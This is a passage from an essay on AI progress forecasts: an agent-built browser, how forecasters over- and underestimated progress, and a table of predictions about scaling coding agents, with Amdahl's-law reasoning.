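People were sceptical of the announcement at first because the project was failing its automated checks and had no build instructions. After Cursor added instructions, Willison got the browser running. It displayed Google's home page mostly right, but with badly styled buttons and a huge plus sign, and it got a quotation mark wrong on his own site. He took the mistakes as a sign that the agents hadn't just wrapped an existing browser engine.

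Willison said this was roughly the quality he had imagined for 2029, though he did not expect such projects to compete with Chrome any time soon. He conceded more than the wording of his prediction required, because a browser that cannot run JavaScript is not a full one and because he was very surprised to see it. The forecast was still far too cautious about how soon agents would try to build a browser and complete most of the work.

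Many other forecasts have erred in the same direction. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked predictions against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public underestimated it the most. But AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they promised within six months tended to take six to 18 months. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts expected the time horizon at 80% success to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and METR measured 3.1 hours before the institute's survey closed.

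But the AI Futures Project has overestimated the speed of progress. In August it judged that progress was running at 70% to 90% of the speed in *AI 2027*, the scenario it published in 2025. Fithian found that models could move from three-minute to 30-minute tasks unusually easily, which is another reason to be cautious about extending past trends.

### What each view predicts for 2027

An automated coder could arrive through larger teams of agents, better models or both, so its arrival would not show who was right about scaling. A company could learn more by having agents build the same list of features four times, using 20 agents and then 200 with a late-2026 model, and the same again with a newer one. The views in this dispute imply different results, but the thresholds here are illustrative because the people who hold these views have mostly not given numbers.

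| What limits automation | Old model, 200 agents instead of 20 | Changes merged without human review | Time from request to release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the number of agents and tokens | Coding at least twice as fast | Over 60%, even with the old model | Falls sharply with more agents |
| The models' judgement | Coding less than 1.4 times as fast | Over 60% only with the new model | Falls sharply only with the new model |
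| A shortage of good tests | Twice as fast only on well-tested features | Over 60% only on well-tested features | Falls sharply only for well-tested features |
| Work outside the code | Possibly twice as fast | Possibly over 60% with either model | Falls by less than 40% in all four versions |

The speed thresholds come from Amdahl's law. If a tenth of the coding has to happen in sequence, going from 20 agents to 200 makes coding only 1.4 times as fast. For that increase to double the speed, at least 96% of the coding must run in parallel. The 40% limit assumes coding takes 40% of the time between a request and its release, so even instant coding would save no more than that. People who expect agents to take over meetings, specifications and decisions would predict a larger reduction in that time.

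The 60% figure is the target of the engineer whose bot was approving and merging about 16% of his team's changes in November 2026. A company could reach 60% immediately by lowering its standards, so it would also have to count how many of the unread changes needed fixing in the following months.
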